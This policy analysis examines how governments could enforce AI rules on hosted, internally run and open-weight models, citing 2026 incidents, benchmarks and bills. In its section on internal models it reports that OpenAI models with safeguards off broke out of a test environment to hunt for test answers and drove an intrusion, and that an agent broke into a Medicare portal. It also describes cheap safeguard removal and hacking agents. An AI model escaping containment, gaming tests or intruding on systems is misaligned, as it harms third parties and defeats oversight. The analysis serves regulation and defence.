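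Commerce could reply that access amounts to handing over the technology, because it lets a rival copy a model's abilities by distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers that engineers can also, with much work, reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version customers run, yet the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States exempts that version. Rozenshtein, a law professor, finds a more plausible basis for controls in the model's outputs, because instructions for a cyberattack might count as controlled technical information. That would support controls on those answers, but it would justify cutting off all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters had failed, and the two sides disagreed about whether they had.

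The letter also relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners from every country. Four members of Congress from both parties wrote to ask whether Commerce had consulted and given public notice, as the statute requires before it controls an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and didn't need to (S&P Global, 2026).

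Kessler added that AI companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the government's voluntary scheme for testing models before release. He may be right that the threat improves cooperation, but a company can't comply in advance with an unpublished standard. Anthropic itself accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set by statute. A similar order under such a law could take effect just as fast, with much less doubt about who may issue it and on what evidence.

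### Models that run only inside the developer

The US government knew about Fable 5 before its launch because it had worked with Anthropic to test the safeguards. But the most serious AI incidents of that summer involved models that OpenAI was running internally.

In the test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI switched off the safeguards that customers would encounter, to measure the models' full ability to carry out cyberattacks (OpenAI, 2026). The models broke out of the test environment to look for the test's answers. After investigating, OpenAI identified one of them as the main driver of the intrusion. That model was a research prototype that the company never meant to release, so a duty that begins at public launch would never have applied to it.

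OpenAI says its security team discovered the unusual activity internally. But OpenAI noticed it only after Hugging Face had contained the attack and the FBI knew about it, according to people familiar with the investigation cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. Both accounts may be true if the team discovered the activity itself, but late. There had been warning signs weeks before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

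The Australian case took much longer to come out. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. It retrieved some data that was not public, though OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the sequence:

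| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |

OpenAI found the breach by reviewing billions of test and training runs, which it could do only because it had kept records of them. It then took four more weeks to send an email. In another case that year, a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site, and the company confirmed it only after Reuters reported it (Nolan, 2026).

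A ban on running models without safeguards, even internally, would also forbid the tests that reveal what a model can do, and regulators want those results. Rules on how securely a company must contain such tests, who monitors them, and how soon it must report an escape would interfere much less with testing. These rules would have to apply whenever a model's outputs can reach outside systems, even if the company has not launched a product.

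Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly" or refusing independent checks. The government's advisers also suggested making it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by a model it developed. This offence would apply to the developer whether or not it had released the model. It would be easier to enforce against a California-based company if that company had Australian customers or assets to lose.

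### The kill switch bill

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House. It would require developers of the most powerful models to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and the Department of Homeland Security could order developers to use it. According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, the triggers include a loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

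Under a bipartisan bill, a company would pay up to $2 million a day if it lacked a working kill switch and up to $20 million a day if it defied a shutdown order, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A week of defiance could cost $140 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

The bill's reach inside a company is less clear. According to Tom's Hardware, the shutdown power applies when a "deployed" model causes catastrophic harm, and the duties fall on companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. On a narrow reading, a prototype that nobody outside the company can use is not deployed and earns nothing. The draft is dated 13 July, before OpenAI disclosed its role in the intrusion, which may explain the poor fit. Congress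 could fix this by defining deployment to include internal use, as Howard's definition does.

The timing is harder to fix. If the sources in iTnews' report are right, a shutdown order would have come after the attack was over in the Hugging Face case and months late in the Medicare case. A switch helps only if somebody is watching the model and knows when to use it. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu, he has also said that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models.

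### The hospital and the chatbot

The table applies the five questions about enforcement to cases A and B, and to an agent that a developer runs internally.

| Question | A: hospital triage tool | B: public chatbot | Agent inside the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the authorities identify the party? | Yes | The company, yes; its users, only if it checks them | Yes |
| Can they see a breach? | Usually, through logs, staff and complaints | Partly, through users, researchers and the company's reports | Rarely, unless the company or a victim reports it |
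| Can the law reach that party? | Yes | The company, where it does business; many users, no | Yes at home, less surely abroad |
| Does the expected penalty outweigh the gain? | Probably, if the state fines public hospitals | Only if the maximum is high | Only if the maximum is high and breaches come to light |
| Can anyone prevent or undo the harm? | Staff can overrule the tool or stop using it | The host can block requests or withdraw the model | The developer can stop the agent if it notices in time |

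Deployment rules work well for the hospital partly because medical licensing and patients' complaints already expose it to scrutiny. But the supplier may know more than the hospital about why the tool failed, so a regulator would need access to both.

The state can fine the company that runs the chatbot for missing safeguards, and injured users can sue it. A fraudster using the chatbot from abroad may never face a court, but the company can close the account and refuse further requests. This protection lasts only as long as the fraudster needs the company's servers.

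The penalty needed to deter violations inside a developer depends heavily on the chance of detection. Suppose that hiding an incident saves a company $20 million in lost business and that outsiders discover one in ten hidden incidents. By Becker's formula, the penalty must exceed $200 million to deter concealment. If inspectors with access to the company's logs raised the chance of discovery to one in two, a penalty just above $40 million would be enough.

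## Deployment rules where anyone can run the model on private hardware

A company that hosts a model has powers over its customers that it doesn't have over someone who runs a downloaded copy on a private machine. How much this matters depends on which models a private machine can run and how capable they are.

### What fits on a private machine

To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to keep the weights in fast memory. The amount it needs is roughly

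memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter.

Developers often publish a model's parameters, or weights, at 16 bits (two bytes) each, and users can round them to 8 or 4 bits with some loss of quality. At 4 bits (half a byte), a model with 30 billion parameters needs about 15 gigabytes (GB). GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, has 744 billion parameters (Sivesind, *Alert*, 2026), so it needs about 372 GB at 4 bits and 744 GB at 8 bits.

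Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 GB of memory, enough for the smaller model at 4 bits and the text it is working on. GLM-5.2 would need at least twelve such cards. The research group Epoch AI puts the price of one at under $2,500, so twelve would cost less than $30,000, plus the cost of connecting them. Sivesind writes that anyone can run GLM-5.2 on consumer-grade hardware, but this uses "consumer-grade" loosely. A user can keep most of the weights in a computer's ordinary memory, which is cheaper, but the model then answers slowly.

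Most people who want to run a model of that size at full speed will rent the hardware, as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the 8-bit version on data-centre chips in the cloud. It also reproduced two of Z.ai's own benchmark scores, partly to check that the rounding had done little damage to the model's performance. A criminal could rent the same chips. The cloud company would have a name for the paying customer, possibly a false one, but it wouldn't ordinarily see what the customer asked the model.

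"Private hardware" can therefore mean a home computer for a small model, but a large one needs an expensive server or rented machines. Small models are improving, though. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a single top gaming card could run models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners Mythos Preview, a closed model with unusual skill at finding software flaws. With the same lag, a model that runs on a gaming card would match it between October 2026 and April 2027. This is a rough guide because Epoch AI measured general ability, not hacking skill. It also warned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

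### How far open models trail closed ones

Testers usually measure the lag between open and closed models by finding the closed model that an open model has just caught up with, then counting the months between their releases. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this for cyberattacks in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each. The other is a group of simulated networks that a model has to break through by itself. In one network, The Last Ones, the attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI thinks a human expert would need roughly 20 hours.

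CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on hacking, software, science and mathematics. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of general ability. In October 2026 it published a separate estimate for hacking, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares results on 17 benchmarks, eight of them private.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
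|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber benchmarks | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall ability | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Best open models, general index | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open models, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
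| *How far behind are open models* | Open models, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open models, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The longer lag on private benchmarks suggests that open models do relatively well on questions their developers could have seen. I would not read much into a difference of a month or two between the other rows, because the testers used different tasks. AISI's comparison over time is more informative. It previously measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released through most of 2025, so the gap on its tests has narrowed.

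A short lag can still mean a large difference in ability, because closed models improve in jumps. AISI counts Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, among the biggest jumps it has seen. In CAISI's test of attacks on the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview 57%. GLM-5.2 scored about 39% at detecting one kind of flaw, against 32% to 37% for Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. That is the main score in Sivesind's article, whose headline made the much broader claim that GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos at finding bugs.

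Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, the next leading open model, came closer. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) does not give a lag in months, but it reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access. The simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-run network would be harder to attack.

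By September, open models may have caught up with the April jump. *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cites an American AI developer's tests of the newest open model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). The developer reported that the model could build complete exploits (working attacks on software flaws) about as well as Mythos Preview. An American developer has a commercial interest in warnings about Chinese rivals, but NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, identified the model as the most cyber-capable open one so far.

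Safeguards add little to the delay. The House committees put the cost of stripping them from Zhipu's model at a few thousand dollars.

Rules on hosts can therefore keep a dangerous ability from the general public for some months, and perhaps a little longer from people without a server. AISI says this gives defenders time to prepare, because they can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have something similar. Governments can waste this time. The US order of June 2026 took Mythos 5 away from the defenders approved to use it for two weeks, during which Z.ai released GLM-5.2.

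### Use that no host can see

The clearest evidence of attackers using local models comes from the South Korean security firm Genians. In August 2026, it reported on Kimsuky, a hacking group associated with North Korea's intelligence service, after spending months studying logs from servers the group used to control its malware. Genians found traces of three free programs for running models locally. One had left key files that appear only when someone first starts the program. Another had created a database for asking a model questions about the user's own documents, which in Kimsuky's case could include stolen ones. Genians points out that local models would appeal to a state's hackers because their conversations never reach an outside company.

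The logs contained no evidence that a local model had contributed to a successful attack. They contained many saved web tutorials and no sign that the group had trained or fine-tuned anything, so Genians judged that the group was still learning. The group had also collected software for calling commercial services such as OpenAI's. But The Block's *North Korea's Kimsuky integrates AI into cyberattacks targeting crypto and finance* (2026) quotes Genians as saying that the group is "continuously preparing to integrate the technology into actual attack capabilities".

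Genians could see all this only because Kimsuky had installed the programs on the servers it used for attacks. If the group had kept its models on a separate machine, those logs would not have recorded them.

Open-weight models played a part in several real intrusions in 2026, although it is unclear where the models ran. OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks*, an AI-written entry in an incident database, describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who chose a DeepSeek model because other companies' models had refused to help. The AI's autonomous attacks failed at authentication barriers, but the hacker's manual attacks succeeded.

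The breaches at South Korean banks that autumn did more damage, exposing the personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more institutions (Smalley, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, 2026). CrowdStrike identified infrastructure that the attacker had used (*Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance*, 2026). ARTEX is a free, open-source tool that directs AI agents to look for weaknesses and break in. The attacker ran it mainly with DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, used Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and the hosted model Grok in other sessions, and asked Claude for help finding places to sell the data (Coker, *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, 2026).

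A few weeks later, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) described a spying campaign that used the same tool along with DeepSeek and a second commercial model. The hackers, whom CrowdStrike links to China, targeted more than 200 organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026). CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of the agents' actions because the group's server intermittently made them public.

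None of these accounts establishes that the attackers ran DeepSeek's model on their own machines. DeepSeek also sells access to its models, so the attackers may have opened accounts instead. The difference matters little to a prosecutor in Seoul, who would also have trouble compelling a host in China to act. It matters more to Chinese officials, who could order DeepSeek to close an account but could not recall a downloaded copy of the model. The evidence also comes mostly from careless attackers. Investigators found the South Korean attacker's session histories in open folders on the attacker's own server, and someone who avoided such mistakes and used a local model would probably not appear in any of these reports.

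### Businesses can at least answer questions

Much lawful use is also hard to track. The House committees found that this is true of Chinese open models, and that American companies already use them widely. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) explains that a company can download the weights without any relationship with the developer. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading repository over a year. A company can also rename a model and build it into a product. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot AI, and the public found out only when an independent developer recognised it.

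But when the committees asked, the companies could answer in detail. All three firms they examined briefed them, as Smalley reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on an American provider's machines, where an assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash listed 25 families of Chinese models in more than trivial use, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs. It said it could replace most of them almost immediately, but replacing one built into a larger system might take up to six months.

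"Hard to track" therefore means that nobody has an overall picture. A regulator investigating a company can demand its records and interview its engineers. In case C, where a person runs an altered model at home, there are no engineers to interview, and the regulator doesn't know who is running the model.

### What the law still reaches

After release, a government can still pressure download sites, cloud providers and companies that use the model, and it can prosecute offenders after harm occurs.

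Download sites are the simplest target, because a government can order a repository within its territory to remove a model. But other copies remain for anyone prepared to search. A 4-bit version of GLM-5.2 takes about eight hours to download at 100 megabits per second, which is not much of an obstacle. Z.ai released the model under the MIT licence, so people who have copies may lawfully share them unless a government forbids it.

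Cloud providers are a better chokepoint for the largest models, because most users would have to rent the chips. A law could require providers to verify customers who rent many chips at once, and to shut down a machine after a credible report of abuse. Requiring them to read everything their customers' models produce would be far more intrusive, and many businesses rent private machines to avoid that. Some customers would move to providers abroad. Regulating cloud providers also becomes less useful as small models improve, since a 30-billion-parameter model doesn't need a rented machine. Restricting the hardware for such a model instead would mean restricting the graphics cards that people buy for games.

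Companies that use open models are easier to influence. The business professor Ethan Mollick says a state could end most commercial use of them. That seems right, because large companies face questions from auditors, insurers and customers, and few would risk prosecution to save money on a customer-service assistant. The House committees made a narrower proposal to bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with a few waivers, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. They also want an "AI bill of materials" that would show what AI a product contains. An accurate one would have revealed the origin of Composer 2 from the start.

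Another proposal from 2026 would make American hosts liable for Chinese models. Its effect would depend heavily on who counts as a host. A cloud company that offers Qwen as a ready-made service knows what it is selling and could test it, charge more for it or drop it. A company that only rents out machines may not know which models its customers have installed. Liability could also drive out useful services along with dangerous ones. Hugging Face's security team fell back on a Z.ai model in July, and security teams elsewhere could lose that option if their providers dropped such models to avoid liability.

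Ordinary criminal law applies to a hacker whichever model they use, but someone has to identify the hacker. In South Korea, the authorities found 33 internet addresses linked to the bank breaches, according to Smalley. The police were still trying to establish whether the attacker was one person or an organised group, Lee reported in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026). The best clue to a name was a request to an AI coding tool. The Straits Times' *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China* (2026) reports that somebody had asked the tool to write a security researcher's résumé describing the results of the hacking. The request included an age, an education, a Telegram account and a town in Guangdong province. CrowdStrike thought these details probably belonged to the attacker but said it could not be certain. If they did, a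 prosecution would still depend on China's cooperation.

A specific ban on running altered models would therefore mostly add a charge against people the police had already caught for something else. It might help in a few cases where officers found such a model on a seized computer before its owner had used it.

### Ordinary use and determined offenders

Rules on sites, clouds and businesses could sharply reduce ordinary use of a model while stopping few determined offenders. Their success depends on whether ordinary users or determined offenders cause most of the harm. The table uses invented figures for a model that many people misuse in small ways and a few could misuse on a large scale.

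| Invented figures | Casual misusers | Determined offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Number before the rule | 100,000 | 10 |
| Expected harm from each | $100 | $10 million |
| Total harm before the rule | $10 million | $100 million |
| Share whom the rule stops | 95% | 10% |
| Total harm after the rule | $0.5 million | $90 million |

The rule stops almost 95% of misusers, but harm falls only about 18%, from $110 million to $90.5 million. If there were no determined offenders, the same rule would remove 95% of the harm. Removing tools from popular sites could greatly reduce the harm from sexual images made without consent, because many people each do limited damage with easily available tools. The number of downloads prevented is a nearly useless measure of safety against an attack on a power grid.

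Determined offenders also differ in skill and money, and some would give up if they had to find a hidden copy, pay for a server and set up the software themselves. The 10% in the table represents this group, but nobody knows the true figure. It is probably lower for state hackers such as Kimsuky than for a lone criminal, and it will shrink if somebody has already prepared an altered model that runs on one graphics card.

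### The person in case C

The table compares the person in case C with a company that runs the same open-weight model for its business.

| Question | C: altered model at home | Company running the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Can the authorities identify the party? | Rarely, unless the user makes a mistake | Yes, once they know which company to ask |
| Can they see a breach? | They may see the harm, but not the use of the model | Through records, staff and customers, if they look |
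| Can the law reach that party? | Only if the user is at home or in a country that cooperates | Yes, where the company does business |
| Does the expected penalty outweigh the gain? | Seldom, because the chance of detection is so low | Usually, if the maximum penalty is high enough |
| Can anyone prevent or undo the harm? | Only defenders at the target, or police who find the user in time | The company can stop using the model, though replacing it may take months |

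Enforcement in case C is easier if the user needs a model too large for a home computer. Someone who rents chips to run GLM-5.2 leaves a payment record, even if the name on it is false, and the provider can switch the machine off. Someone who runs a 30-billion-parameter model on their own gaming graphics card leaves no such record, and only they can switch the machine off.

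## Controls on releasing model weights

The person in case C can run an altered model at home only because a developer published the weights. Once weights are published, everyone who has a copy decides separately what to do with it, instead of one identifiable company deciding for every copy.

### The last decision that covers every copy

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) points out that a developer loses all of a host's powers over each downloaded copy. A government that acts after publication has to deal with everyone who holds a copy, and even near-perfect compliance isn't enough. Suppose 50,000 people download a model, and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of stripping out its safeguards and sharing the result. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. Everyone else can then download the altered version.

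Developers sometimes try to keep some control over released models through licence terms. Meta's licence prohibited military uses, but Chinese military users allegedly adopted its models anyway (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). Meta can enforce its licence only if it can identify the user and find a court with power over them.

Because nobody can reverse a release, a delay can be worthwhile even when the danger is unlikely. Suppose a month's delay costs the public $10 million in lost benefits, and the model has a 2% chance of causing $1 billion of harm. If a month of testing would catch half of such dangers, the delay prevents an expected $10 million of harm and breaks even. The case for controlling release therefore depends heavily on how good the tests are, since tests that caught nine in ten dangers would prevent an expected $18 million of harm, and tests that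 caught one in ten would prevent only $2 million.

Dries Buytaert, on his site dri.es, calls irreversibility the strongest argument for restricting an open release. He would still block a release only in exceptional cases, where safeguards in products and rules on their use could not prevent a serious danger in time.

### What a test can say about altered copies

Testing a model before release is less useful if anyone can change it afterwards. Toh and Jain argue that a good result for the tested model is weak evidence about altered copies. They cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing.

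Developers can reduce this problem by testing altered copies themselves. An ordinary test of a model that refuses harmful requests roughly measures the dangerous ability available from the unaltered weights, but the danger of a release depends on the most that attackers can get by altering the weights with the budgets they have. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers estimate this by attacking their own model, through malicious fine-tuning and direct edits to the weights, and compare the result with what existing tools offer. They also recommend setting a lower danger threshold for an open model than for a hosted one.

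OpenAI did something like this with gpt-oss, the open-weight model it published in August 2025. Its researchers made the model as capable as they could in biology and hacking through further training, and found that it still trailed o3, one of the company's closed models. The result is useful evidence, but it covers only attacks about as good as OpenAI's own. Better methods can raise *C*(*b*) after publication, so a cautious rule would leave a margin.

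Other researchers try to make models resist harmful retraining. The best results so far come from filtering dangerous material out of the data before pre-training, so that the model never learns it. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that undoing the filtering's effect takes orders of magnitude more fine-tuning than undoing safeguards added after training. In *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 paper by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, or 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

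According to the protein paper, the computing for one full adversarial fine-tuning run costs about $50. Training costs rise roughly in proportion to a model's size, so the same run on a model a hundred times larger might cost $5,000. An attacker would also have to collect the missing material and pay for failed attempts. The expense and effort would deter many casual users, but not a state or a well-funded criminal group.

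The protein paper's experiments used models that learn patterns in protein sequences, much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses without harming their work on other proteins. The effect was stronger in larger models, which is encouraging because larger models are generally more capable. Filtering would probably be harder for hacking, because much of what a hacker needs to know is ordinary programming. Tse and colleagues add that a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied through a search tool.

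Methods meant to make a finished model forget something have done worse. Tse and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading methods of this kind. *DETER* (2026) instead suppresses the unwanted abilities during pre-training. For now, a developer who claims that a model resists tampering should have to show how much time and money outside experts needed to break it.

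### Five ways to control a release

| Instrument | Who must comply | How a breach would show |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to test before release | The developer | The weights appear without a test report; a careless test is harder to spot |
| Licence to release | The developer, who must wait for approval | The weights appear without a licence |
| Delayed or tiered release | The developer and the approved early users | The weights appear early, possibly from an unknown source |
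| Export control | Anyone who sends controlled weights abroad | Company records or network logs, if someone checks them |
| Safe harbour | Only developers who want the legal protection | The developer cannot prove that it met the conditions |

Publishing a model without permission is among the easiest breaches of AI law to detect, because the developer announces the release. Under Becker's formula, the penalty needs to be only slightly larger than the developer's gain when punishment is nearly certain. A duty to test is harder to enforce because a regulator has to judge how well the testing was done. It also leaves the release decision with the developer, who may interpret the results too optimistically. A licence gives that decision to officials, who may be too cautious or too slow.

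Tiered release gives some people access before others. Tse and colleagues would publish models in a green zone, restrict or stage access to those in a yellow zone, and suspend release of those in a red zone. Toh and Jain want regulators to assign the tiers, and would never make the most capable models downloadable. However, weights that are handed out early can leak. In February 2023, Meta offered its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights for anyone to download. Early users cannot leak the weights this way if they only have access to the model through the developer's servers.

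In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models. The rule explicitly excluded open models, as Just Security notes. In May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule.

The exemption was logical, since a licence to send a file to one country achieves little if people there can download it. But it also meant that a developer who needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer could have published them to the whole world without one. A government could close that gap by treating first publication as an export to every country. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help after developers have lost control of their weights,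 but only at the right chokepoints.

A safe harbour protects a company that meets set conditions from some legal risk. It is fairly cheap to enforce because the company has to produce the evidence. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes one that would encourage open release. American AI companies want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. In exchange, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation. Anyone could see a missed release date, but the evaluators would need enough independence to fail a model when a release was due. A safe harbour also has no effect on a company that doesn't want the protection, such as a foreign developer with no American business.

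### Open models under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. A developer who publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information on the model's architecture and use, is exempt from the first two duties but must still have the copyright policy and publish the training data summary.

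A developer loses this exemption if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 also deny the exemption to models whose licences allow only research or non-commercial use, or add conditions for services above a certain number of users. Charging for the model can also end the exemption.

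Someone who modifies a model becomes its provider if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission looks for fine-tuning that uses more than a third of the original training computation. That is over a thousand times the share that Dolphin's developers needed to change Qwen's answers. A person who removes a powerful model's refusals may greatly increase its risk while using far less computation than the guide figure.

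The Act doesn't require approval before a release. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet their duties. Özcan and colleagues report that the code concentrates on safeguards before release and on documentation, because open models are difficult to monitor afterwards. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also have a model withdrawn from the market, but people who have already downloaded the weights would keep them.

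### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July, according to Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026). During those eleven days, officials in Washington argued over how to respond, but only Moonshot and the Chinese government could have stopped the release.

Downloadable weights could make an outright ban on Chinese AI models nearly impossible to enforce, according to *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026). *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that officials were also considering milder measures, including limits on government purchases and warnings about cybersecurity. The Commerce Department had studied putting several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List the year before. The list mainly restricts what others may supply to a listed company, so listing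 Moonshot, for example, would do more to limit its access to chips than to stop Americans from using its models. ChinaTechNews, however, writes that listing the companies would effectively block American access to their technology.

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, then accused Moonshot of breaking chip rules by using restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand, and of distilling Anthropic's Fable model (ChinaTechNews (2026), *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*). Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan (2026), *White House*). By 24 July, the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, and Beijing was apparently considering export limits that would cover open-weight models (Uren (2026), *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*).

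American technology companies campaigned against restrictions, including in a public letter, but the industry was divided. Toh and Jain list Anthropic and OpenAI among those who favour keeping the most advanced models closed, and Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face among supporters of open weights. These positions match the companies' business interests. Anthropic sells access to hosted models and loses customers to free ones, while Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model. Critics such as Stout are right to consider who would profit from a ban, but Anthropic's interest in restrictions doesn't show that the danger is small.

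The dispute also concerned the federal government's voluntary review of new models, which excludes open-weight ones. An essay in Tech Policy Press argues that the review should include them. One objection is that users can remove an open model's safeguards. The essay responds that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation, and that the possibility of removal is no reason to omit them. It concedes that a review means little unless the government can restrict models that fail it.

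The exclusion is hard to defend on safety grounds. If a reviewer finds a problem in a hosted model a month after launch, the company can still fix it, but a developer can't recall weights that others have downloaded. Open models therefore need the earlier review more, even if the government can only advise the developer to wait.

### Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced its open model GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and held back the weights for two weeks. It had trained the model on hacking tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, and at first gave access only to selected security partners. The company admitted that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public.

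GLM-5.3 was better at hacking than its developer, Z.ai, had expected. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's figures, which show a rise from 24.4 to 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of building working attacks from known flaws. The previous model, GLM-5.2, had come out two months earlier.

Z.ai published the weights of *GLM-5.3* on 28 August, and they remain available on Hugging Face. The licence is stricter than GLM-5.2's MIT licence but still allows local use, fine-tuning and commercial use. According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a company with annual revenue above $10 billion must pass a security review before offering the model as a service. This condition covers only the largest cloud companies, which Z.ai can identify, unlike private users. It might also disqualify Z.ai from the EU's exemption for open licences.

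Tse and colleagues, who include Z.ai staff, present the release as an example of staged access. The two-week delay gave defenders some time, and Z.ai said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws. But the delay was short, since software maintainers often get 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes the details. Z.ai also announced the length of the delay before finishing its tests, which suggests that it was deciding how to release the model, not whether to. The hacker behind the South Korean bank breaches used GLM-5.3 in some sessions that autumn.

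### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals to regulate the most advanced AI. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The proposals differ in when the government would step in:

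- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.
- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm that their models do to third parties through unintended actions. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, had published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

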